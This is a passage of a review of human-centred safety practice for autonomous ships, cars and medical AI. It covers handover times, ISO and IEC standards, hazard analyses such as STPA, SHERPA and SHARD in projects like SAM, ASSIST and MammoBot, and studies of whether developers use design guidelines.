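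Monkhouse presents the result as a proof of concept and calls for more work to find out whether engineers could use it in ordinary product development. The case studies can't show whether other analysts would find the same hazards, because the method's inventor carried out most of them. The method could also be slow, since it involves going through a long list of competencies. That may add to the growing size and complexity of safety analyses, which a workshop at the start of Monkhouse's research identified as a problem.

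### Users and misuse in the road rules

ISO 26262 deals with failures, so it covers users mainly through controllability. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a failure, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, engineers use ISO 26262 for a camera that stops working, and ISO 21448 for a working camera that cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

As Neurohr and colleagues note, analysts who follow ISO 21448 consider both direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse creates a hazard, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a busy town, while indirect misuse makes other hazards harder to control, as when a driver reads instead of supervising. A developer who claims to follow the standard must look for such behaviour, but has to find out what drivers are likely to do. Interviews and trials help, because engineers who know a system's limits may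 not foresee how someone who doesn't know them will use it.

Neither standard sets a minimum time for a handover, but UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, sets one for cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements.

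In June 2026, the UN forum behind that regulation approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The main document for vehicle approval, number 185 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. According to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system and use a safety case to show that their vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk.

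The forum also considered a parallel set of rules for worldwide use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by monitoring once vehicles are in service. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted both documents explained in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The forum has therefore moved away from fixed figures like the ten seconds and towards arguments that each manufacturer must make and defend.

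The UN regulations on automated driving systems require manufacturers to give users clear guidance on how the system works, its limits and what precautions to take, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes this requirement but worries about the "fallback user", the person who may have to take over. It wants the role to be clear and consistent across different sets of rules, and it opposes making users responsible while the system is driving. Draft guidance on the UN rules covers interactions between the system and its users, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance introduces no new obligations.

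Information for users is necessary, but it is a weak defence on its own. A driver who understands that the car can signal for help at any time may still be asleep when it does, so the safety case needs to cover that situation too.

### How long does a handover take?

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a driving simulator when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A typical driver took about four and a half seconds after monitoring the car and about six after reading a magazine. A ten-second limit would therefore have been ample for the typical driver but far too short for the slowest.

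Drivers also take longer to steer steadily again than to take the wheel, and Hawkins and colleagues' figure of about 35 seconds is for steady steering. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and more than 1,200 metres in 35. A driver could therefore respond within the limit and still be steering badly a kilometre later.

These results support a minimum warning time, but they more strongly support designing cars that can reach a safe place when nobody responds. A manufacturer that relied on the typical response time would leave the slowest drivers unprotected, who may include people who are tired or unwell.

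Developers of ships should not simply borrow the figures. An operator ashore may first have to work out which ship needs help, and cannot feel the ship move. But a ferry that can hold its position on a calm canal may be able to wait minutes for the operator. Hoem and colleagues did not time anyone in their workshop, but they suggest presenting future scenarios in a simulation, which would be a good opportunity to time people's responses.

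### What each industry has fixed

| Subject | Ships | Road vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifications | Fixed for some uncrewed vessels in the UK; IMO recommends at least the standard for seafarers | An ordinary driving licence |
| Time to take over | "Ample time" recommended, with no figure | Normally at least ten seconds before a lane-keeping car starts to stop itself |
| Attention | IMO recommends duties that keep operators attentive | Lane-keeping cars must check that the driver is available |
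| Knowledge of the system | IMO recommends training and familiarisation | Manufacturers must give users clear guidance |
| Foreseeable misuse | Left to analysis | Left to analysis, with ISO 21448 as a framework |

The binding rules for ships in this table set requirements for the person, while those for road vehicles mostly cover how the vehicle interacts with the person. This makes sense because a shipping authority can require every remote operator to hold a certificate. A car maker cannot require its customers to train in the same way, so the car has to check whether they are awake.

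Each industry could learn from the other. Certified operators get bored too, so a ship could check whether its operator is responding, as long as the employer does not use the results for surveillance. Car makers could make more use of workshops like the one on milliAmpere2, in which people who had not designed the system asked what would happen after the vehicle stopped.

In both industries, the developer still has to work out what information a person needs at the moment of handover. A rule that the screen must show who is in control is much easier to write than one that tells a designer how to show a half-submerged log so that a tired operator understands the danger.

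IMO drafted its code so that it could later become mandatory. Inspectors could enforce some of the human-centred provisions, such as an independent override or a single point of control, almost as written. "Ample time" would need either a figure or an agreed way to calculate one, because an operator may have half an hour to take over a ship on the open ocean but less than a minute at a harbour entrance.

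## How is this done in health care?

Medical device makers combine human factors with risk analysis through two international standards. ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, which means designing and testing displays, controls and instructions so that people can use the device safely. Both are voluntary in themselves, but regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognise them, so a manufacturer that does not follow them will need other evidence that its device is safe.

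### How a use error becomes a hazard to control

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies how its device could harm someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduces the risks it finds unacceptable. It then checks that its risk controls work and haven't created new risks, and it keeps collecting information once the device is in use. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

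IEC 62366-1 deals with risks that come from use. It defines a "use error" as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A nurse who misreads a confusing screen has made a use error, but the manufacturer has to look for its cause in the screen. The term excludes deliberate violations that no reasonable interface could prevent.

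Suppose a nurse wants an infusion pump to deliver a sedative at 1.5 millilitres an hour, but the decimal key doesn't register and the pump runs at 15. In the vocabulary of ISO 14971, the drug is a hazard, and a patient connected to a pump running ten times too fast is in a "hazardous situation". (An STPA analyst would call that situation the hazard.) The harm is that the patient stops breathing. To find and control such a problem, the manufacturer would:

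1. Describe who will use the pump, on which patients and in what surroundings.
2. Look for features of the interface that could lead to use errors, such as a stiff decimal key.
3. Write out the scenarios in which a use error could hurt someone.
4. Choose which scenarios to test at the end, mainly by how severe the harm could be.
5. Try early designs with users and fix what goes wrong.
6. Test the final design with typical users in the chosen scenarios, and trace each use error to its cause.

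ISO 14971 also ranks the remedies. The manufacturer should first try to make the design safe, for example with a keypad that makes the decimal point hard to miss. Protective measures come next, such as a pump that will not exceed a set limit for each drug. Warnings and training come last. Human-centred guidelines are most useful for the first kind of remedy, because they suggest designs that make the error less likely.

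Protective measures also need to be maintained. Many pumps store their dose limits in a "drug library". HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, examined such pumps and advised that a pump's safety case should specify how the hospital controls changes to this library. Otherwise, somebody could load an old version and the pump could accept a dangerous dose.

Manufacturers choose test scenarios by severity because nobody can reliably estimate how often nurses will miss a decimal point. The final test doesn't give a reliable rate either. The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users, and by the rule of thumb in the drone example, even if none of 15 people makes an error, the true rate could be as high as 20%. The test is much more useful for learning why people make an error than how often they make it.

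AI makes use errors harder to recognise. With the pump, an observer knows that 15 is wrong. But a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis has used the software as its designers intended, and whether this was an error depends on whether the diagnosis was right.

### SAM: a pump that adjusts the dose by itself

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on infusion pumps that might one day adjust a patient's drugs without instructions from a nurse. The researchers worked with an intensive care unit in an English hospital, where a doctor currently prescribes a drug and a nurse prepares the syringe, loads the pump and sets the rate. They wrote four scenarios with different degrees of automation and used them to ask people about risk, handovers and the investigation of accidents.

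Sujan, White and colleagues report 26 interviews about autonomous pumps with patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators. Some of the concerns they raised would be hard to find in a diagram of the pump. Staff had already become worse at calculating doses by hand after earlier "smart" pumps began doing the arithmetic. A second nurse usually checks the settings, and the two nurses often use the check for teaching. Nurses also see how the patient is feeling when they visit the pump, and patients worried that autonomous pumps would keep nurses away from the bedside.

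The team analysed the work in three ways. They used FRAM to examine how everyday variations in giving drugs might combine. They used SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, to study human error. In SHERPA, the analyst breaks a task into small steps and classifies each one, for example as an action, a check or a communication. Each class has a short list of possible errors. A check, for instance, might be missing, incomplete, too late or on the wrong object. For every credible error, the analyst records the consequence, how critical it is, whether a later step would catch it and what might prevent it.

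The question about later steps is especially useful for automation. If a nurse loads the wrong syringe now, the second nurse may notice while checking the rate. If the pump sets the rate and nobody makes that check, the mistake is no more likely to happen, but staff lose their best chance to catch it.

The third approach, NHS Digital's SMART toolset, supports the analysis that the NHS's clinical safety standards require. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. Analysts can present each hazard as a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then mark the controls that should block each path.

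In a bow-tie diagram for the hazard "the patient receives too much sedative", the causes on the left might include a wrong syringe and an outdated body weight in the patient's record. A barcode scan could stop the wrong syringe from being used. On the right, a breathing monitor could alert a nurse before the overdose becomes fatal. The diagram makes it easy to see when the same control appears on several paths. If "the nurse notices" appears on both sides, one busy person is expected both to prevent the overdose and to rescue the patient from it.

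SHERPA thus finds errors within a task, while the bow-tie shows what stands between an error and an injury. Neither would readily reveal that patients value the nurse's visits, which came from the interviews. The project ended with six recommendations:

- Developers should consider the patient's experience and relationship with clinicians.
- Training should preserve clinicians' core skills and teach them the limits of AI.
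- Hospitals and other providers should consider creating specialist AI roles.
- Analysts should study hazards across the whole clinical pathway or system.
- Developers should design for awareness of the situation, handovers and variation in how people perform.
- Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up an integrated framework for the safety of health-care AI.

The University of York does not link each recommendation to a method, though the first two closely match the interviews. The recommendations also rest on expectations, because the researchers studied current work and hypothetical pumps. Only a trial could show whether nurses would spend more or less time at the bedside with an autonomous pump.

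### ASSIST: an AI that listens to emergency calls

In a cardiac arrest, every minute of delay before resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by 10%, according to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*. Ambulance call handlers fail to recognise at least a quarter of cases. The Danish company Corti developed an AI to help. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, it analyses the handler's questions and the caller's answers during the call.

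On past calls from Copenhagen, the AI recognised 84% of cardiac arrests and call handlers recognised 75%. The AI also raised false alarms on 3% of other calls, compared with 1% for handlers. That difference matters because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls. If 100 of 10,000 calls were cardiac arrests, the AI would correctly flag 84 and wrongly flag about 300 other calls, so about one alert in five would be right.

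In a later randomised trial, handlers who received the alerts did not recognise more cardiac arrests. Sujan, White and colleagues include this trial among the few real-world studies of health-care AI, which generally find less improvement than tests on past data had suggested. Handlers may have distrusted the alerts, received them too late or already suspected a cardiac arrest. Measuring the accuracy of the AI on its own can't show which of these happened.

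To adapt the AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, the ASSIST team began by studying the work system. Preston and colleagues explain that they used the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model to organise what they learned from observations and interviews. The table gives examples of questions that each of the model's six elements might prompt about a cardiac arrest alert.

| Element | Question |
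| --- | --- |
| People | What if the caller is panicking or reluctant to give resuscitation? |
| Tasks | Will the alert interrupt the handler in the middle of an instruction? |
| Tools and technology | Does the AI still work when the phone line is poor? |
| Organisation | Who answers for the decision if the handler overrules an alert? |
| Physical environment | Can the handler notice the alert in a busy control room? |
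| External environment | Which regulators and standards apply to the AI? |

The model's main point is that the answers affect one another. For instance, a handler may be willing to overrule a doubtful alert, but less willing if the employer investigates every overruled alert that proves correct.

Preston and colleagues say the team used the analysis to help develop recommendations for using the AI, but they do not list the recommendations. The University of York reports that the team used the staff interviews to define the conditions in which the AI should operate and the safety requirements for the clinical system around it, and then started a safety case. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) had planned both parts of the work in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. Two of the paper's six authors worked for Corti. This gave the project access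 to the technology, but it is also a reason to want an independent review of the safety case.

The project's interviews and task analysis left several design choices open. The AI could flash an alert, or list the symptoms it had detected and leave the decision to the handler. It could also give reasons, but the handler would need time to read them. Handlers already have ways of dealing with difficult calls, such as calming the caller, rephrasing a question and listening for the patient's breathing in the background. A designer who knew this might have the AI suggest a useful question when the caller's answers were ambiguous.

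### Deriving guidelines from hazards

In the drone example, the team started with a guideline and used hazard analysis to turn it into a requirement. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) did the reverse in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, deriving guidelines from hazards. They studied software that analyses a medical image and proposes a diagnosis, which a clinician then accepts or rejects.

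They argue that a new analysis is needed because ISO 14971 concentrates on risks that lead directly to patient harm and doesn't fully capture how clinicians interpret and trust AI. This is partly fair, but their review of standards leaves out IEC 62366-1, which is entirely about how people use a device.

The analysis used STPA and identified four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, inaccurate diagnosis and clinicians' loss of trust in the software. It also identified five hazards. A clinician might rely too much on the AI, reject it without good reason or misunderstand its output. The AI's explanations might be unclear or inconsistent, or communication between clinician and software might break down.

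Hagiwara and colleagues' control structure consists of the clinician and the diagnostic software, which includes a module that explains its results. They found 12 ways in which five control actions, such as "the clinician verifies the diagnosis", could be unsafe, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. The scenarios fell into four groups: limits of the algorithm, limited computing resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. They looked for recurring patterns in the last two groups and generalised these into six guidelines.

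| Guideline | Example of an unsafe action behind it | Feature in the prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make explanations clear | The explanation is incomplete or unclear | Structured panels and a short written summary |
| Show the system's status and reliability | The software gives a misleading diagnosis | Progress indicator and confidence score |
| Let clinicians ask for more explanation | The clinician doesn't ask for clarification | Buttons for further explanation |
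| Encourage a suitable level of trust | The clinician accepts the output without checking it, or ignores it entirely | Prompts to reflect and verify |
| Keep different explanations consistent, and point out conflicts | Conflicting explanations mislead the clinician | Agreement score |
| Limit mental effort | The clinician doesn't review the output properly | Uncluttered layout with patient details |

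Most of these guidelines would be familiar to readers of MITRE's ten themes. The hazard analysis adds a recorded reason for each one, although the table linking unsafe actions to guidelines covers only 11 of the 12.

The validation was much narrower than the guidelines. It tested only the idea behind the agreement score, that a clinician should be more careful when two methods of explaining the same diagnosis disagree. Hagiwara and colleagues used 40 images of moles and of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One pair of methods highlights the parts of the image that influenced the AI. The overlap between the highlighted areas averaged only 0.13 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Another pair ranks medical concepts by their influence, and these rankings agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

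Hagiwara and colleagues treat scores of 0.4 or less as a sign of possible danger. The average score is 0.13 and scores vary little, so nearly every image would set off a warning based on the highlighted areas, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. In their example of the benefit, the AI confidently labels an unusual mole as melanoma, and a "relatively low" score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again. If that score uses the same measure of overlap, it is nearly three times the average, so the two methods agreed unusually well on this image.

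They also did not report whether the AI was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. They acknowledge that two methods can agree on the same mistake, and that disagreement does not prove a diagnosis wrong. No clinician used the prototype, though they plan user studies. The hazard analysis is therefore a good reason to consider the guidelines, but the 40 images provide almost no evidence that following them would lead clinicians to make safer decisions.

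### A robot that supports patients during mammography

During a mammogram, the patient has to hold still in an awkward position against an X-ray machine. Some people with little upper-body strength can't do this, and staff can't hold them because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes MammoBot, a system in development that uses two robotic arms to support the patient. A factory robot can avoid most injuries by keeping away from people, but MammoBot has to hold someone who may never have used a robot before and probably won't use this one again for three years.

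The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and potential users, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. They produced a diagram of eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and an initial list of 19 requirements.

They then combined two techniques, SHARD and STPA. SHARD, a relative of HAZOP, has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the X-ray, the analyst uses them to ask what happens if the exposure doesn't take place, takes place without a command, comes before the patient is steady, comes after the patient has tired, or uses the wrong settings. The team used SHARD mainly for technical and procedural problems, and STPA for unsafe actions by people.

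The STPA separated the radiographer's errors from the patient's because they need different remedies. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before the patient is stable. A patient might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or fail to mention pain. A clearer screen may help the radiographer, but it won't help a patient who is facing the X-ray machine and afraid to complain.

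Many of the hazards involved no broken part. They arose because someone acted too early, misread the state of the robot or trusted it too much. The team responded by tightening all 19 requirements and adding eight. For example:

- The robot originally had to obey the radiographer within one second. It must now first confirm that it has finished starting up, that the patient's posture is valid and that the patient is ready.
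- The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.
- After an interruption or unexpected movement, the system must check the posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness again.
- The screen must show whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage.

Of the 27 requirements, 13 trace back to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. This supports using two techniques, but less strongly than it seems to, because the team deliberately limited STPA to human actions and the results were bound to differ somewhat. A full STPA might have found much of what SHARD found.

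Some of the new requirements could also conflict with the patient's comfort. Each extra confirmation prevents a premature action, but it may also keep the patient longer in a position that already hurts. Another requirement makes the arms adopt a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after a fault. Most people would find this a relief, but someone who depends on the arms to stay upright could slump, so the team needs to establish how much support each patient requires until staff arrive.

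Several requirements still lack numerical values, such as how long a posture must remain stable before the arms may move. Stefanakos and colleagues used a model of the procedure and expert judgement, and they describe the results as inputs to further testing. They plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials.

### Can guidelines from one clinical system serve another?

Hagiwara and colleagues warn that their guidelines may not carry over to systems that plan treatment or predict how an illness will develop. Even systems that only advise a clinician can differ greatly in how much time they allow for a decision. A dermatologist looking at a mole can usually take several minutes, while an ambulance call handler may have seconds. The table shows how four of the Hagiwara guidelines might apply to the cardiac arrest alert and to an autonomous infusion pump.

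| Guideline | Cardiac arrest alert | Autonomous pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show reliability | A simple alert may be better than a score that the handler has to interpret | The nurse needs to know if the pump is using old data |
| Offer more explanation | Little use during the call, but helpful for reviewing it later | Useful when a new nurse takes over |
| Prompt the user to reflect | Could delay resuscitation | Sensible before a large change of dose |
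| Point out conflicting explanations | Irrelevant unless the AI gives several | Irrelevant unless the AI gives several |

The prompt to reflect is the clearest case of a safeguard that could become a hazard. When someone is assessing a mole, a pause does little harm and may prevent needless surgery. In a possible cardiac arrest, a pause may be fatal, and delay usually does more harm than unnecessary chest compressions. The call handler should still trust the AI only as far as is warranted, but the developer has to encourage this in another way, for example by having the handler practise with correct and false alerts before a shift.

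Hazard analysis methods transfer between systems more easily than the lists of hazards they produce. Researchers had already tried SHARD and STPA on a robot that helps people dress before Stefanakos and colleagues applied them to MammoBot, a mammography robot. But a dressing robot doesn't normally hold someone in an uncomfortable position, so its list of hazards would have lacked some of the most important ones for MammoBot.

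The same software can also need a fresh analysis when it is used in a new place. The Corti AI came from a city where callers mostly speak Danish, and the Welsh service covers large rural areas where an ambulance may take longer to arrive. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026), a review of 236 publications, describes such technology as "inconsistently implemented and poorly understood". An ambulance service therefore can't yet rely on much experience from elsewhere.

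IEC 62366-1 requires the manufacturer to describe the intended users, patients and surroundings. A developer who wants to borrow a guideline from another system can start by comparing these descriptions for the two systems, along with how much time users have and what happens if the AI is wrong. If all of these are similar, checking the guideline with a few local users may be enough. If any differs substantially, the developer should return to the unsafe action the guideline was meant to address and ask whether it can occur in the new system and whether the same remedy would still help.

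*Development of a design system for an AI call intake assistant* suggests an inexpensive way to check borrowed guidelines. The researchers had a prototype but no written account of what its users needed. They interviewed five of its developers to recover the assumptions behind it, turned these into preliminary requirements, and had 14 dispatchers review and refine them. A hospital could similarly write down the assumptions about staff and their work behind the guidelines it borrows, then ask its own staff where those assumptions are wrong. This would probably catch a prompt that takes too long to read, but staff may not foresee rare failures, so the hospital would still need its own hazard analysis.

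## Do developers use human-centred guidance, and does it make systems safer?

Few studies have examined whether developers use human-centred guidance, and most of them describe patchy use. Hardly anyone has measured whether the guidance reduces harm. Use alone is weak evidence of safety, since a team could consult a guideline for every screen and still build a dangerous ferry, while another could build a safe one from experience without opening a guideline. Evidence on both use and harm would help in judging whether adapting guidelines and checking them against a hazard analysis is worth the time and money.

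### The York review of 22 projects

Preston and colleagues looked for human-centred work in 22 projects supported by a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Seven were in health and social care, four in road vehicles, three in shipping, two each in manufacturing and aviation, and one each in mining, space, farming and quarrying. They noted where each project had taken a human-centred approach, then judged in hindsight where such an approach could have added something.

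One of the most common approaches was to consult people with an interest in the technology. For example, one project surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users about a robot for assisted living, and another convened a panel on the use of AI at sea. According to Preston and colleagues, only ASSIST, the project on emergency calls, used a method for understanding the wider work system around the machine. Others, such as SafeSCAD, called themselves human-centred in the narrow sense.

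The reviewers found a human-centred approach to safety in only a minority of projects, including some that had used STPA, for instance on a factory robot. In a project on fruit-picking robots, the reviewers found a list of hazards with severity scores but couldn't tell whether the team had considered the whole system.

The figure of one project in 22 depends on what counts as a method for understanding the work system, and Preston and colleagues do not give their criteria. A less strict reviewer would probably have counted SAM, the infusion pump project. Their table describes SAM as focusing on the clinical system and not on the technology, and SAM's researchers had also used FRAM to examine how nurses give drugs in practice.

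The reviewers were not neutral. They advocate the approach they were looking for, they work at the university that ran the programme, and Sujan had helped to plan ASSIST, the only project that met their standard. Many of the projects had also not aimed to meet that standard. A team checking whether a satellite's software can detect wildfires, for example, may have had good reason to leave the firefighters' working conditions to others.

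All 22 were research projects from a single programme, so the review can't show what companies do before they sell a product. But it suggests that even researchers funded to study safety often leave out the people and organisation around the machine.

Preston and colleagues planned to develop a human-centred assurance framework that would work alongside SACE, the method for building a safety case. Preston was still working on it in August 2025, according to the University of York's *Staff spotlight* (2025), and the university does not appear to have published it since. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) had published a related approach that March, the "BIG argument", which covers AI safety at both the technical and sociotechnical levels.

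Developers already have many principles to draw on. Hughes, Jia and Sujan (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, extracted 330 from papers on that subject alone, because nobody knew how much the papers overlapped.

### Do safety and requirements engineers work together?

Guidance about people usually affects a machine's design through its requirements, so it matters whether the people who write requirements work with those who analyse hazards. Martins and Gorschek (2016), in *Requirements engineering for safety-critical systems*, reviewed 151 papers from 1983 to 2014 on finding, writing and checking safety requirements. They called for closer integration between the two disciplines. They also found that most approaches lacked evidence that they were useful or usable, and that new ones tended to be abandoned early.

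Madugalla and colleagues report that only 11 of the review's 151 papers (about 7%) proposed an approach that properly combined safety analysis with requirements work. About 95% offered no meaningful evidence about usability, and 73 proposed approaches that never appeared in another study.

These figures describe what researchers proposed, and companies may do better or worse. Martins and Gorschek (2020) therefore interviewed 19 practitioners at 11 companies for a second paper, *Requirements Engineering for Safety-Critical Systems*. Madugalla and colleagues report that none of the companies had requirements engineers who regularly took part in safety teams. Staff gathered requirements in informal interviews and unstructured meetings, wrote them down mainly to demonstrate compliance, and had little contact with users. Madugalla and colleagues also report that 61% of the companies managed requirements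 with only word processors and spreadsheets. No whole number of companies out of 11 makes 61%, so that figure must count something else or be wrong.

The separation both studies describe would make human-centred guidelines harder to apply, though neither study looked specifically at such guidelines or at autonomous systems. For example, a hazard analyst might find that drone operators press "accept" before they are ready to take control. If the analyst never meets the engineer who specifies the button, the finding may stay in a hazard log while the button goes into production unchanged.

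Human factors specialists are rare even in research on how to close this gap. *Requirements Communication in Safety-Critical Systems* (Vilela, Castro and colleagues, 2019) found 60 studies on how engineers communicate about safety requirements. The proposed approaches involved safety engineers in 29 of these studies, human factors experts in two and operators in one. The search ended in February 2018. Martins and Gorschek were co-authors, so the paper does not independently confirm their earlier work.

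Newer evidence is more limited. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) sets out 20 principles for assuring systems that use AI. Experienced practitioners who examined the principles in a workshop identified critical gaps in assurance, including in how people and autonomous machines work together. One workshop can't show how common such gaps are, but it gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

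### Car makers have too few specialists

For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people at Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo and Autoliv. Five were human factors experts, four were engineers working on automated vehicles, and one was both.

Most of them said human factors knowledge went mainly into the displays and controls. Most also said the experts seldom or never spoke directly to the developers. One expert could talk to the developers' group leader, but only rarely to the developers. Another described an attempt to put one interface specialist in every team, which failed because the company didn't have enough specialists.

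The companies developed software in short cycles, and each team was responsible for finding the information it needed. Short cycles could suit human-centred design, which also works in repeated rounds, but a trial with drivers can take longer than a cycle. Only a few interviewees mentioned running such trials, and only for new functions.

Developers who apply human factors only to the interface miss much of how an automated car affects people. For example, a clear dashboard does not help a cyclist behind a car that brakes for no visible reason. One expert cited a requirement that nothing the vehicle does should surprise other road users, and admitted that the company was "not yet very good at managing such requirements".

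The same expert described a "requirement bible" for the driver interface, a long list that the company had drawn from research and common human factors knowledge. Staff did not assume that every requirement applied, because that depended on the context. This is close to using guidelines as prompts for inquiry. People at this company therefore used the guidance and tailored it, but mainly for the driver interface.

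The interviewees all worked in one country, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. Human factors experts may also tend to think that their companies neglect human factors. But a safety engineer also complained that there was no framework for such requirements. *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), by the same group, lists ownership of these requirements as one of three areas to investigate. If nobody owns the requirement not to surprise cyclists, each team can reasonably assume that another team is handling it.

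### Checklist, teaching aid or argument?

Google's People + AI Guidebook is a public collection of advice on designing products that use AI, with chapters, examples and worksheets. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 people who had used it, from 23 product teams at 14 organisations. Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google.

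The researchers mainly expected to hear how people used the guidebook to design products, but they also heard a great deal about teaching and persuasion. One designer had given a talk based on it to 60–80 colleagues, and others had used its chapters as the outline of an internal course. People with no experience of AI used it to teach themselves.

Teams also used the guidebook to support their arguments. A product manager explained that, without principles to refer to, a discussion about a feature could come down to personal preference. When data scientists doubted whether the findings of a small interview study would generalise, a researcher could point out that the guidebook supported the findings. This helps safety only if the guideline is right for the product. For example, a designer could win an argument by citing advice that suits a music app but would distract nurses if applied to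 a product they use.

Many teams seem to have understood this. Eleven of the 23 had written their own guidelines, using the guidebook as a benchmark. A designer working on medical diagnosis said that however good such a resource was, the team would still have to "pick and choose what is relevant for us". Another designer gave the example that a voice assistant unsure of what a user said should repeat the request for confirmation, whereas a text chatbot should offer several options.

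Yildirim and colleagues report that teams used the worksheets to start discussions, and they describe little that resembles box-ticking. On one medical diagnosis project, members separately wrote down who the product was for and what it was meant to do, and found that they disagreed. Such a disagreement also matters for hazard analysis, because analysts can't identify misuse until the team has agreed on the intended use.

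The guidebook often came too late to prevent problems. Most participants learned about serious problems during testing or after launch, when changes were expensive. Some felt limited in questioning whether a product should use AI at all, because their job was to provide AI solutions. A guideline that advises against automating a task is of little use to a designer who rarely gets to raise that question.

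The interviews show how willing users apply guidance, but not how many developers ignore it, because everyone in the study had experience with the guidebook and had become an advocate of it. The researchers recruited no engineers or data scientists, and most of the products involved features such as search, recommendations and text prediction, where bad design rarely injures anyone. Two of the researchers had helped to develop industry guidelines, although they did not conduct the interviews.

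Designers also need to know what the technology can do before they can apply a guideline to it. A designer who wants a ferry's screen to show uncertainty, for instance, can't learn from a collection of guidelines whether the object detector produces a usable measure of it. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) found in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* that designers and AI developers invent makeshift ways of showing each other low-level details of their work.

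*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) combined a survey with interviews of people who build commercial AI, and found that what developers do differs from the guidance on involving stakeholders. As in the car industry, guidance alone was not enough to change practice.

### Does using guidance reduce harm?

No published study seems to have compared accidents or injuries between autonomous systems designed with human-centred guidelines and similar systems designed without them. The closest comparisons are between hazard analyses. Guiochet's detailed analysis of the robotic walker found 16 hazards, while a quicker workshop had found six. The CRIOP workshop on the ferry milliAmpere2 found weak points that an earlier hazard analysis had missed.

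Both results suggest that a more thorough search finds more hazards, but neither isolates the effect of guidelines. Guiochet's analysts used guide words and diagrams. The ferry workshop was based on a method that includes checklists of good practice, but it also differed from the earlier analysis in other ways, such as having the operator ashore. Finding hazards improves safety only if someone then removes them and checks that the remedies work.

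Studies of guidelines tend not to measure safety. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) tested a tool containing 22 guidelines for responsible AI. Fourteen researchers, engineers, designers and managers saw either this tool or a Microsoft checklist on fairness. The aim was to learn whether people in different roles could use the guidelines and whether the guidelines matched the EU AI Act and ISO standards. A guideline could meet both criteria and make no difference to the finished product. The study of the disaster warning app did test a design based on guidelines, but did not compare it with one made without them.

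Yildirim and colleagues' interviewees often thought the guidebook had improved their products, but several found the improvement hard to measure. They mostly described impact in terms of things like adoption, satisfaction, engagement and task completion time. Some of these could be misleading for a supervised machine. For example, drivers may be very satisfied with an assistance system because it lets them stop paying attention.

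A system can score well on a measure closer to safety and still not improve outcomes. Corti's AI did well on past emergency calls, but in the randomised trial its alerts did not help call handlers recognise more cardiac arrests. Similarly, a guideline might lead to a display that operators understand better in a test but that does not help them act sooner in an emergency.

#### What accidents can show

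Accidents also provide evidence. Cummings traced the death in the Uber crash in Arizona to missing requirements for alerting the driver and detecting distraction, both common subjects in human-centred guidelines. The case shows how ignoring such advice can contribute to a death.

Accident investigations can't show how much guidelines reduce risk in general, because investigators study the systems that fail. Nobody counts the systems that had no accident even though their designers ignored the guidelines, or those that had one even though their designers followed them. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missing requirement look more obvious than it was at the time.

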